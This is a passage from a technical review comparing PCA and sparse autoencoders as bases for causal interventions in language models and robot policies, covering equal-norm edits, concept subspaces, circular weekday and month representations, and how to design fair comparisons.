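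A few latents can be enough to change an answer without being necessary to produce it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied the same task in GPT-2 with latents that each responded to a particular name at the last token. Ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 0.67 logits on average when the latent's name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise, which is good evidence of specificity. But the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly when 15 such latents were ablated together. If the 15 represent different names, only one or two of them matter for any given prompt, so ablating them all may have removed little more that was relevant to each prompt than ablating one did. A stricter test of necessity would ablate every latent that responds to the same name.

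### Robot policies at equal edit norm

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* makes the most carefully matched comparison. It edited two models that control robots, OpenVLA and π0.5, both built on models that process images and language. OpenVLA outputs movements as tokens, while π0.5 outputs continuous movements through a separate network called the action expert. Each model attempted 20 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove, from ten starting states.

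The study fitted PCA and trained the SAEs on the same activations. For each task, it looked for directions whose activity changed at recurring events, such as grasping or releasing an object. It searched all the SAE's latents, the 64 leading principal components, 64 ICA components, 64 random perpendicular directions and the activation's own coordinates. It also took the difference in mean activation between moments inside and outside these events, which gives a direction without any ranking.

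The SAE edit reduced the selected latent to 60% of its value. For every other method, the researchers moved the activation along the chosen direction by the distance the SAE edit would have moved it at that step.

| Edit | π0.5 success, % (95% interval) | OpenVLA success, % (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 (97.5–100.0) | 72.0 (66.5–77.5) |
| SAE latent | 77.0 (74.0–80.0) | 72.5 (67.0–78.0) |
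| Principal component | 79.5 (78.5–80.0) | 73.0 (67.5–78.5) |
| Original coordinate | 83.0 (81.0–84.5) | 71.0 (65.5–76.5) |
| ICA component | 84.0 (82.5–85.0) | 73.0 (67.5–78.5) |
| Random direction | 89.0 (86.0–91.5) | 70.5 (65.0–76.0) |
| Difference in means | 90.5 (87.5–93.0) | 72.5 (67.0–78.0) |

In π0.5, edits along the SAE latent and along the principal component both did clearly more damage than edits along a random direction or the difference in means. The edits had equal norms, so the extra damage must come from the choice of direction. The size of the edit also mattered, because even the random direction caused almost half as much damage as the latent.

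The results don't show whether the SAE or PCA is more effective. PCA's interval lies entirely within the SAE's, and the difference of 2.5 points is five of 200 attempts. This overlap doesn't prove that the two are equally effective. An interval for the difference itself, calculated task by task, would be a more sensitive test.

The intervals may also understate the uncertainty. With 200 independent attempts, a success rate of 79.5% would have an interval of about ±5.6 points, far wider than the one reported for PCA. Resampling the starting states within each task would give an interval as narrow as the reported one if, for nearly every task, the attempts all succeeded or all failed. About four of the 20 tasks would then account for PCA's failures, and a change in one task's outcome would move the score by five points, twice the gap between the two methods.

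In OpenVLA, no edit changed the success rate by more than the noise, so the test can't rank the methods there. The edits may have been too weak. In another experiment at the same layer, the researchers set latents to zero instead of to 60%, and the success rate fell from 68.0% to 48.8% on average.

The two edits were not perfectly matched. The PCA edit subtracted a distance set by the latent, regardless of the component's own value, so it was closer to steering than to ablation. It was also zero whenever the latent was inactive. PCA might have done better or worse with an edit designed for it.

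A drop in success rate is also weak evidence of what a direction represents. When the study suppressed event-related latents in π0.5, success fell by 24.0 points on the task used to select them and by 26.9 points on a different task. The latents probably contribute to movements that many tasks share, so the drop is not evidence that they represent a concept specific to one event.

The same experiments show why the edits kept the SAE's reconstruction error. At OpenVLA's layer 31, the SAEs explained 99.5% of the variance, but replacing activations with their reconstructions cut the success rate from 68.0% to 34.8%. In π0.5, the same replacement had almost no effect.

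### Other direct comparisons

Few other studies seem to intervene with both methods. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) used both to steer a network that predicts fluid flow, aiming to synchronize the predicted oscillations with a target. Under the same steering procedure, the SAE improved one measure of the velocity field by 26.1%, PCA by 16.0% and the original coordinates by 4.1%. On another measure, only the SAE brought the field closer to the target than no steering did. The SAE's advantage is clearer here than in π0.5, but the network models fluid flow rather than words or facts, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

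*ICA Lens* found that ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA when a classifier could use only a few features, but this was a probing test, not an intervention.

In their experiment on deceptive answers, Tiwari and colleagues compared latents with a single supervised direction instead of with principal components. Removing the direction of a truth probe at layer 20 flipped the model's answer on 18.1% of statements. Ablating 16 latents that were both aligned with the probe and important to the answer flipped it on 12.1%. Removing the direction therefore changed more answers, but the researchers did not match the norms of the two edits.

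### Groups of latents for countries and relations

If an SAE divides a concept among several latents, a researcher needs a way to find them all. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that are active together across the layers of Gemma-2-2B. They ran a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three solved examples, and kept the five most active latents at each token and layer. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their values along the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After they removed latents that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, the remaining linked latents formed separate groups.

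Some groups corresponded to a country and others to a relation such as "capital" or "language". The researchers steered the model by setting one group to zero and raising another. Given a prompt for the capital of China, the model output "Abuja" when they replaced the China group with the Nigeria group. It output "Chinese" when they replaced the capital group with the language group, and "English" when they made both changes.

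| Task | New concept, % | New relation, % | Both, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, whole groups | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Country facts, one latent each | 83 | 83 | 75 |
| Word translation, whole groups | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Verb forms, whole groups | 48 | 23 | 19 |

The researchers also tested how specific the ablations were. After they ablated the groups for one country and relation, accuracy stayed at 100% for other country facts and for verb forms, and at 93% for translation. Ablating the verb groups was less selective, lowering accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

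The edits left out the reconstruction error. This can't have done much harm to the country answers, which remained correct after the ablations. The losses on translation and verbs are harder to interpret, because omitting the error and ablating the latents could both have contributed.

Editing whole groups of latents scored 10 to 15 points higher than editing single latents on country facts, and Deng and colleagues infer that each concept is spread over many latents. This is plausible, but editing a group changes many layers while editing a single latent changes only one, so the group's advantage could come partly from the larger change. Editing random groups with the same number of latents in the same layers would help to separate these explanations. Hoang and colleagues used a similar control in their trigger-word task, with 20 random sets of similarly active latents.

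The researchers found the groups automatically but chose among them by hand. For country facts, they picked groups whose ablation changed the model's top answers in a sensible way. They could not rely on the latents' written descriptions, because none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. They tested steering with new question wordings, which guards against groups that work for only one prompt, but did not test the selection procedure on new countries.

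### Concept subspaces and random subspaces

Studies of subspaces more often include a random subspace of the same size as a control. Whether this control is informative depends on how success is defined in the experiment, as *Beyond Language* illustrates.

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for a subspace that represents a piece of reasoning regardless of its form. They wrote 18 kinds of reasoning, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. In each of five language models, they averaged the activations for each kind of reasoning across all six forms, then applied PCA to the 18 averages and kept ten components.

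They then swapped this subspace between two forms of the same reasoning and measured how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. The overlap was 90–96%, compared with 60–74% when they swapped the ten leading components of ordinary PCA and 44–56% when they replaced the whole activation. Ordinary PCA mostly found differences between forms, so its lower overlap shows how much the fitting data matter.

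Random ten-dimensional subspaces, however, preserved about 99% of the tokens. Edits score higher on this measure the less they change, and an edit that changed nothing would score 100%. Swapping the concept subspace should also change little, because the two inputs contain the same reasoning and the subspace captures differences between kinds of reasoning. Yuan and Su recognise that random swaps are close to no edit, but they argue that their subspace is different because removing it changes the output, with a KL divergence of 0.05 to 0.43. Removing a five-dimensional subspace for the form had a larger effect in every model, at 0.70 to 2.02, and they do not compare removing their subspace with removing a random one.

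The confidence intervals also need to be read with caution, because in all five models the reported overlap lies above its own 95% interval. This may be because the overlap comes from the best layer while the interval covers several layers.

A swap between different kinds of reasoning would test use better, because the hypothesis would then predict a particular change in the output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to this in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. Their main model, Llama-3.1 70B, saw up to 48 solved examples and then had to name the thing described, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite".

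The researchers used a method related to PCA to find directions that the middle and late layers share. They then corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the shared subspace from an uncorrupted run. With 24 examples, restoring it recovered up to 90.9% of the lost log-probability of the right word when they corrupted the descriptions in the examples, 87.8% for the answers and 98.2% for the final description. Random subspaces of the same dimension recovered far less.

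Subspaces of equal dimension can still produce edits with different norms. On average, a random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional activation space contains only r/d of the squared distance between two activations. A subspace chosen because activations vary along it contains much more. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies subspaces for the language in which a maths problem is written, the selected subspaces scored between 0.479 and 0.740 for how much of the relevant variation they captured, while random ones scored between 0.0028 and 0.0276. The random control in the Llama experiment therefore shows that the selected subspace contains much of what distinguishes the two runs, but part of its advantage over the random subspace may come from making a larger edit. A comparison with restoring the whole activation would show how much the selected subspace leaves out.

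Their transfer test is stronger evidence, because a subspace that merely correlated with the answers would be unlikely to pass it. They took the difference between two concepts in a prompt with one set of examples, rotated it to fit a second prompt with a different set, and added it to the activation in the second prompt. They learned the rotation from some concepts and tested it on others. The edit moved the model's preference towards the new word by up to 17.1 units of log-probability, nearly as much as an edit using a subspace taken from the second prompt itself.

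Ablation gave a weaker result. Removing the subspace lowered the log-probability of the right word by just over 1 at the most sensitive layers, cutting its probability to about a third. The model did not fail completely, so the same information may also exist outside the subspace. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours high-variance directions and may miss others that matter to the task.

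### When selected latents miss most of a change

A small set of latents may likewise contain only a fraction of what a researcher wants to change. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, found an extreme case when editing weights instead of activations. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 3,865 number theory problems, then projected the resulting weight change onto the decoder directions of latents that were especially active on number theory.

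The projection kept about 2.1% of the change's length with SAEs of 16,384 latents and 3.5% with SAEs of 262,144. The paper calls this share "energy", but that term more usually refers to the ratio of squared lengths, which would be 0.04% and 0.12%.

Adding the whole change to 14 selected layers raised accuracy on number theory from 29.6% to 39.4%. The best projected version reached 33.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The researchers attribute the failure to a mismatch between directions in activation space and changes in weights. However, the projected edit was about 50 times smaller than the full one, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of the failure.

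The researchers projected onto only a few selected latents, so the loss doesn't show that the SAE's dictionary lacks the necessary directions. The paper labels both configurations "rank-3". If this means three directions per layer, three random directions in the model's 2,560-dimensional residual stream would keep about √(3/2,560), or 3.4%, of a vector's length. The selected latents kept no more than that. Evidently, latents that respond to number theory problems need not point in the directions along which training improves the answers. A few high-variance principal components could fail in the same way.

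### Why case studies tend to favour the tool they test

Most of these studies favour the method that the researchers set out to test. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers know their own tool best and spend most of their effort on making it work. For example, Deng and colleagues combined groups in whichever way worked best for each task, but always compared the result with the single latent that had the largest effect.

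Studies that propose a subspace usually compare it with a random one, and studies that propose a way of choosing latents usually compare the chosen latents with other latents, so even a large improvement may not show whether PCA or an SAE would have done better on the same behaviour. Researchers also choose the behaviour and the measure of success, often after seeing where their method works, and they are probably more likely to publish a success than a failure.

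Even the negative result on Gemma-3 fits this pattern, because the paper proposes adding the whole weight change and uses the SAE projection as a baseline. The near tie in π0.5 is an exception, because that study designed its whole procedure around SAE latents, including the selection rule and the size and timing of every edit, and editing a principal component still did almost as much damage.

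## Concepts that occupy several dimensions

Most of the comparisons so far involve concepts such as "Europe", which a researcher can try to add or remove along one direction. Other concepts have ordered values, and some of these, such as the days of the week, form a cycle. A model can represent the days as a ring, which needs at least two dimensions. PCA and SAEs capture a ring differently, so the shape of a concept's representation can determine which tool looks better in a test.

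### Weekdays and months in a ring

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that can't be broken into simpler ones. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation splits it into independent coordinates, as might happen with latitude and longitude, or into alternatives that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. A ring can't be split in either way, because a point's position along one axis restricts where it can be along the other.

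The researchers expected an SAE to cover a circle with many latents, and neighbouring latents to have similar decoder directions. They therefore linked latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity and treated each connected group as a cluster. For each cluster, they rebuilt activations using only its latents and ran PCA on the results. In GPT-2, separate clusters arranged the days, the months and the years of the 20th century in circles. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the concept was present. The method used the SAE to isolate each concept from general text and PCA to show its shape.

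Engels and colleagues next tested whether models use the rings to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. In both models, the two leading principal components at the day or month token formed a ring at many layers. GPT-2 also has rings but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have a ring without being able to do this arithmetic.

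### Swapping Monday for Thursday

In a simplified example, the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day another 51.4° around, which puts Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). If two principal components span this plane, replacing Monday's values on both with Thursday's moves Monday exactly to Thursday. The same two components are enough for all 42 swaps between different days.

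Suppose an SAE has one latent per day, with a decoder direction that points at that day. Setting the Monday latent to zero moves the activation to the centre of the ring, which represents no day. A researcher who expected the edit to produce another day would count this as a failure, even though the SAE describes the ring perfectly. Swapping the values of the Monday and Thursday latents adds the same vector as the PCA swap.

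But latents often overlap. Suppose each latent has a value of 0.5 on its own day and 0.4 on the days before and after. These values rebuild the ring almost exactly. For a Monday input, zeroing the Monday latent then halves the activation's distance from the centre but doesn't change its angle, because the Sunday and Tuesday latents add up to a vector that points at Monday.

| Edit to Monday's activation | Result | Distance from centre | Day at that angle |
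|---|---|---|---|
| Swap both components | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1.00 | Thursday |
| Swap the first component only | (−0.90, 0.00) | 0.90 | Between Thursday and Friday |
| Separate latents: zero Monday | (0.00, 0.00) | 0.00 | None |
| Separate latents: swap Monday and Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1.00 | Thursday |
| Overlapping latents: zero Monday | (0.50, 0.00) | 0.50 | Monday |
| Overlapping latents: swap Monday and Thursday | (0.05, 0.22) | 0.22 | Between Tuesday and Wednesday |
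| Overlapping latents: swap all that are active on either day | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1.00 | Thursday |

With overlapping latents, the edit must change every latent active on either day, here six of the seven. Those six have an edit rank of only 2. A test that allows two components and two latents would therefore favour PCA, and a test that ablates one latent would favour it even more.

### What edits to the ring changed

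Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the five leading principal components of the activation at the day's token to the day's place on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they inserted Thursday's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average.

In early layers, the circular edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and it usually did better than swapping all five components. The comparison with the five-component swap is unfair because that swap left the rest of the activation unchanged. Traces of Monday may have survived there, whereas the circular edit erased them.

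They also moved the activation to points across the plane, both inside and outside the circle. In Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. This fits a ring, but seven separate day detectors with directions spread around the plane would also make the answer depend mainly on the angle. Without any intervention, the activation for "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday and the one for "very late on Monday" shifted towards Tuesday, which suggests that the model can place times between the days.

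One experiment compared the edit at layer 8 of Mistral in two planes, one from the SAE's weekday cluster and one fitted to the principal components of the task prompts. The researchers measured the old answer's score minus the new answer's, so lower is better. The result was −2.01 for the SAE plane and −2.58 for the prompt plane. When they applied the same two planes at layer 6, the result was −2.32 for the SAE plane and 0.029 for the prompt plane. The SAE plane was slightly worse at layer 8 but transferred much better to layer 6. The experiment tested one concept in one model, and the SAE plane itself came from running PCA on a cluster of latents.

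Even a successful edit to the ring doesn't show that the model calculates by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the same rings at the day and month tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, but they found that the model does a different calculation at the end of the prompt. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

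They showed this by using DAS to find subspaces for the inputs and the answer, then swapping the answer subspaces between ordinary sums and calendar questions. When they inserted the result of "6+8=" into a question about months at layer 18, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the result of a month question into a sum, the model answered 14 or 114 in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. A ring for the answer appeared at the final token only around layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

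Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one MLP, which represent the sum using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. These periods suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years. Steering along the circles moved the answers towards the intended values, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, so the circles may represent only part of the sum.

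These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues. Changing the ring at "Monday" changes which day enters the calculation, and the calculation can still be ordinary addition. Engels and colleagues studied other models, though, which may calculate differently.

### Rings and waves that come from PCA

A ring in a PCA plot is weaker evidence of circular structure than it appears, because almost orthogonal activations can also produce one. Suppose the average activations for the seven days of the week have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.01 between neighbouring days and 0 between all other pairs. The days then spread almost evenly over six dimensions, but the first two principal components still place them on a perfect circle in calendar order.

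The days appear as a circle in the first two principal components because the components are sine and cosine waves whenever the similarity between points depends only on their distance around a cycle. Here the slowest wave has slightly more variance than the others, so it comes first. The plane of the circle contains only 34% of the variance between days, compared with 100% for a flat ring.

PCA can also produce waves from a path that never turns back. If each small step from cold to hot adds a new, independent direction to the activation, the first component follows half a cosine wave along the path, and the second follows a full wave. Together they contain about 76% of the variance, and plotting one against the other gives a smooth arch. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a related example with vectors arranged so that each resembles only its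 neighbours on a circle. When the researchers kept only the top five components, ripples appeared in the curve, and vectors far apart on the circle became alternately similar and dissimilar.

A researcher who fits a probe can also find a ring that isn't there. The averages for the seven days can differ along at most six dimensions. If five components capture five of these, a probe fitted to the averages will explain, on average, five-sixths of the variance in the target circle, even if the researcher shuffles the days. For the twelve months, it will explain only five-elevenths, so months are the stricter test.

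An intervention can distinguish these cases. The researcher rotates the activation by one day within the plane of the ring and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model relies on the ring, this changes Monday to Tuesday and moves the answer forward by a day. If the days have almost independent directions and the output responds linearly to each, the rotation has only about 11% of the effect of a full swap, and the answer stays the same. Swapping everything outside the plane should then have the other 89% of the effect, but should have no effect if the model relies on the ring. Repeating the test with a plane fitted to shuffled days would show whether calendar order matters.

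Edits by Engels and colleagues are evidence against independent directions. If the directions were independent, then under the same assumptions, inserting a point on the circle and setting the rest of the activation to its average should have only part of the effect of replacing the whole activation, about a third for days and 18% for months. They found nearly the full effect in early layers. This supports a real circle but doesn't prove it, because later layers don't respond linearly.

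In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3-8B infers from a few examples which relation a prompt is about. After corrupting the prompt, they restored a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions from the clean run, which recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Restoring the other 4,000 or so dimensions recovered none of it. The results show that swapping the rest of the activation as well can be informative, and that some task information needs far more than two dimensions.

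### How SAEs cover a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found a curve in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that both tools describe well. To predict the next line break in text with lines of fixed width, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of the variance between them.

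They also trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works across several layers. Ten of its features respond to the character count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters. About two are active at a time. Together, the ten reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the PCA subspace. Ablating it in an early layer greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. They also took a line of 42 characters and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count, changing only the six-dimensional subspace. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. To make the same change with the crosscoder, a researcher would have to turn off the features for counts near 42 and turn on those for counts near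 the new one, in the right proportions.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked how often SAEs represent curves in this scattered way. A manifold is a curved shape with few dimensions, such as a ring. An SAE could capture one compactly, with a small fixed group of latents that are all active at every point, or tile it, with different latents for different regions. The researchers call it dilution when many overlapping latents together capture the manifold and no small group is enough.

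Researchers trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many latents were needed to reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction quality levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension, as expected from dilution. On the manifold for calendar years, some latents were active for years with the same last digit, and others tracked the decade.

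Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several disappointing results with SAEs. Different training runs may divide the same curve differently, so their latents don't match. Steering with one latent moves the activation off the curve instead of along it. Automatic labels are often poor because each describes one latent, which covers only part of the concept.

The ring example supports the argument about steering, because zeroing or swapping single latents failed there even though the SAE had described the ring well. The researchers steered between class averages, such as those for Wednesday and Thursday, instead of editing latents to test the argument, and saw the output probabilities change smoothly. They could have tested the explanation by editing one latent, then the whole group, and comparing the results with those for a concept that has only one direction.

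Other causes account for some of the same failures. Choosing latents by their effect on the output improved steering considerably in AxBench, and Delisle and Tan traced some unstable latents to a single dominant direction. The argument about unstable latents seems stronger for a continuous quantity, such as temperature, than for weekdays, since an SAE has less freedom in where to put its latents when there are only seven separate points.

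The study also found that decoder similarity failed to group the latents for days, colours and temperature correctly, while measures of which latents are active together did much better. Engels and colleagues had found the weekday ring using decoder similarity. Their method needs only a chain of similar neighbours, and neighbouring directions in the simple ring above have a cosine of 0.62. The method could miss a concept whose latents point in less similar directions.

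### An autoencoder whose units are subspaces

Another response is to change the autoencoder. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, each unit is a group of several decoder directions. The encoder computes a few coordinates for each group, and only the groups whose coordinate vectors have the largest norms stay active. Since the coordinates can be negative and have no individual sparsity penalty, one group can represent a whole ring.

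The paper proves that a standard SAE may need many latents for such a concept. For example, if only one latent can be active at a time, representing a continuous circle with N evenly spaced latents gives a worst error of sin(180°/N) times the radius. Keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. Allowing two active latents at a time removes the problem, because two neighbouring directions can add up to any point between them.

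In Mistral-7B, the main contributors to the month ring were 12 latents in an ordinary SAE, but two groups in the new autoencoder. In GPT-2, a classifier given one group correctly identified the member of a family, such as the weekday, in 86.2% of cases, compared with 68.9% when given up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. The new autoencoder reconstructed activations slightly less well, and automatic descriptions predicted its groups' activity less accurately.

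The intervention used prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". At layer 8 of Mistral-7B, the researchers removed the chosen group's eight-dimensional subspace from the activation at "Monday" and measured the total probability the model assigned to all weekday names as the next word. They did the same for months.

| What the researchers removed | Month names, % | Weekday names, % |
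|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1 | 90.0 |
| Chosen group's subspace | 40.9 | 45.2 |
| Next-best group for the same concept | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| Group for the other concept | 84.7 | 88.9 |
| Random subspace of equal dimension | 86.1 | 90.0 |
| Random vector of equal length | 86.2 | 89.7 |

The last row shows that the size of the edit does not explain the drop in probability. But nearly half of the probability remained, so the model could still get much of the information from outside the subspace.

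This experiment counts any weekday as a success, so it doesn't test the ring. An edit that changed "Monday" to "Thursday" would leave the total almost unchanged. The group may matter mainly because it represents "this is a weekday" rather than which day it is. Representing "this is a weekday" corresponds to the intensity component Engels and colleagues found. Swapping the group's coordinates between two days would directly test whether the group matters because it represents which day it is.

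The controls also don't include a PCA subspace or a set of ordinary latents. A seven-dimensional subspace can contain all seven weekday averages exactly, so intervening on eight principal components fitted to weekday names might harm the model's performance as much as intervening on the learned group.

### How many dimensions affect the output

If several latents can share one or two dimensions, the number of latents in an SAE is a poor guide to how many dimensions the model uses. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, propose a measure of the number of dimensions that affect the output. Let J be the matrix that gives the sensitivity of every output score to every dimension of the activation. They average JᵀJ over many inputs, take the eigenvalues and divide them by their sum to get shares λ_i. The causal dimensionality is

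κ = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

If the output is equally sensitive to *n* directions and insensitive to the rest, κ equals *n*. If two directions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, κ is about 1.4. The calculation resembles PCA applied to the output's sensitivities instead of the activations, so it ranks directions by their effect on the output rather than their variance.

Computing κ exactly would take a lot of compute for a large model, so Sarkar and Deka estimated it from SAEs of increasing width. They multiplied each latent's value by the gradient of the output and counted the latents whose average score exceeded a fixed threshold. This count approaches the number of influential directions under three assumptions: the decoder directions eventually cover every direction that matters, the scores rank latents by their true effect, and every latent is active on some input.

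| SAE width (Gemma-2-2B, layer 12) | Latents above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

The researchers set the threshold to select 2% of the smallest SAE's latents, so the first count is uninformative. The number of latents that were ever active grew 15.6-fold from the smallest SAE to the largest, while the number above the threshold grew only 4.35-fold. Wider SAEs therefore mostly added latents with little measured influence.

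The number of influential latents nearly doubled with the last doubling in autoencoder width, so the measured counts don't level off. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the number levels off at about 1,990, close to the 2,304 dimensions of the activation, but that plateau comes from a curve fitted to four points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 4,225. Influential latents also grew more slowly in number than active ones at the original threshold, but with a threshold one-tenth as high, their number grew 21-fold, faster than that of active latents.

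The assumption about scores is weak too, because the scores correlated well with the effects of exact patching (0.84) but poorly with the effects of zeroing latents (0.36) or setting them to their averages (0.19). The assumption that the decoder covers every important direction can also fail, because the SAEs recovered none of the 50 known causal directions in an artificial model.

Even if the assumptions held, counting latents would not measure the number of dimensions. In another set of SAEs, where sparsity varied with width, 28,801 latents passed the threshold in a space of 2,304 dimensions. On the weekday ring, for example, all seven overlapping latents could pass the threshold although they span only two dimensions. If a wider SAE split each of them into ten weaker latents, none might pass.

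## How to run a fair comparison

To compare PCA with an SAE fairly, a researcher can fix everything outside the two tools, give both the same help, and compare them over a range of edit sizes. Matching the number of components to the number of latents doesn't make the comparison fair, because edits with equal counts can change the activation by different amounts. Matching any other single quantity doesn't make it fair either.

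### Fix the test first

The test needs a claim that its results could contradict, such as "at layer 12, the activation at the last token of a city's name has a component that sets the continent in the answer but not the language". The comparison then uses the same model, layer, token position, prompts and counterfactual pairs for both tools, since each of these affects how hard the swap is. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues fix the counterfactuals for every example because the counterfactual largely defines the task. Half of their base prompts about cities are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one, so an edit can't score well by changing everything or by changing nothing. They also drop examples that the model gets wrong before any edit.

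MIB reports each method's score at its best layer, but the highest of 26 noisy scores is partly due to luck, especially for the noisier method. It is safer to choose the layer on separate validation data, using a method that is not being compared, such as full replacement or DAS. The result then applies only to that layer and token, and a method that fails there may work elsewhere.

### Equal data, labels and effort

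It is hard to give both tools the same data. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that training an SAE often takes billions of activations, while PCA needs a few thousand. A practical solution is to compare a public SAE with PCA fitted to a sample of the same general text, and separately compare an SAE trained on task prompts with PCA fitted to those prompts. If a public SAE were compared with task-fitted PCA, a difference in results could come from the data rather than the tools. Even with equal data, a few thousand prompts are plenty for PCA but may be too few to train an SAE with 16,384 latents well.

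A method can use labels at several stages. A researcher can choose what to swap without any continent labels, by taking the leading component or the latent whose written description mentions continents. Training a mask on the expected answers uses many labels. Both approaches are reasonable, but their results belong in separate tables, with DAS among the supervised methods.

The selection rule should also be the same for both tools, and it should depend on interventions, because scores from natural prompts alone can't establish what an edit will do. Even with the same rule and settings, one tool can end up better tuned than the other. Mueller and colleagues trained nearly all their masks at one learning rate, put no penalty on the number of coordinates a mask kept, and say that they did not search settings exhaustively. Without a penalty, training doesn't push a mask to drop harmless coordinates,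 so the mask's size is weak evidence of how compactly the tool represents the concept. It would be fairer to give each tool the same number of trials, say 20 combinations of learning rate and penalty, on the same validation set.

In a model with 2,304 dimensions, the mask can still select from about seven times as many SAE latents as principal components. Restricting the mask to the 2,304 latents that are most active on the task prompts removes the SAE's advantage, but may discard a latent that matters.

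### Compare curves

Varying the penalty on the mask produces a series of edits, from a few coordinates to all of them. For each edit, the researcher records four numbers:

- the edit rank,
- the edit norm,
- the target effect, which is the Cause score,
- the side effects, which are the points of accuracy that the edit costs on the control questions.

Edit norms need a common scale, because a steering coefficient of 5 means different things in different methods. When Bhalla and colleagues steered models towards simple topics, they plotted success against the length of the edit divided by the length of the original activation. Their SAE curves could not start at zero, because they dropped the reconstruction error, which changes the activation even without steering. For swaps, dividing by the distance between the two activations is more informative, because full replacement then has a norm of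 1.

The most useful plot shows the target effect against the side effects. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used this kind of curve to study steering in four chat models. For each of seven behaviours, such as sycophancy, Raj set a limit on how much accuracy the model could lose on three general benchmarks. Raj then chose the steering strength with the largest effect on the behaviour among those that stayed within the limit even at the pessimistic end of a 95% interval. Raj fixed this choice and tested it on new data. Only 37.5% of the fixed settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit when the limit was one percentage point. The share was 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with a limit of five.

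A researcher can do the same with swaps by reporting the highest Cause score with side effects of at most 5, 10 and 20 points. The curves may cross, in which case neither tool is better at every limit. The side-effect score also reflects only the questions in the test. Some of Raj's frozen settings stayed within the limit on the three benchmarks but harmed abilities they didn't measure.

### Why matching one quantity unmatches another

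The quantities to be matched depend on each other, so matching one can leave another unmatched. Suppose that 20 components contain 60% of the squared distance between the activations for Paris and Tokyo. Swapping them moves the activation by √0.6, or about 77%, of the distance. If swapping 20 latents moves it by 30% of the distance, the two interventions match in count but not in the norm of the change.

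The researcher can cut the PCA edit to 30% in two ways. One is to drop components until the rest contain only 9% of the squared distance, but then the counts no longer match. The other is to scale the swap by 0.39, which keeps all 20 components but leaves each coordinate partway between its value for Paris and its value for Tokyo, so the edit is no longer a swap and tests something closer to steering.

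Two edits with equal norms can also change the output by different amounts. The researcher could instead scale them so that both produce the same KL divergence between the original and edited next-token distributions. But these distributions include the probability of the answer, so matching the divergence removes part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

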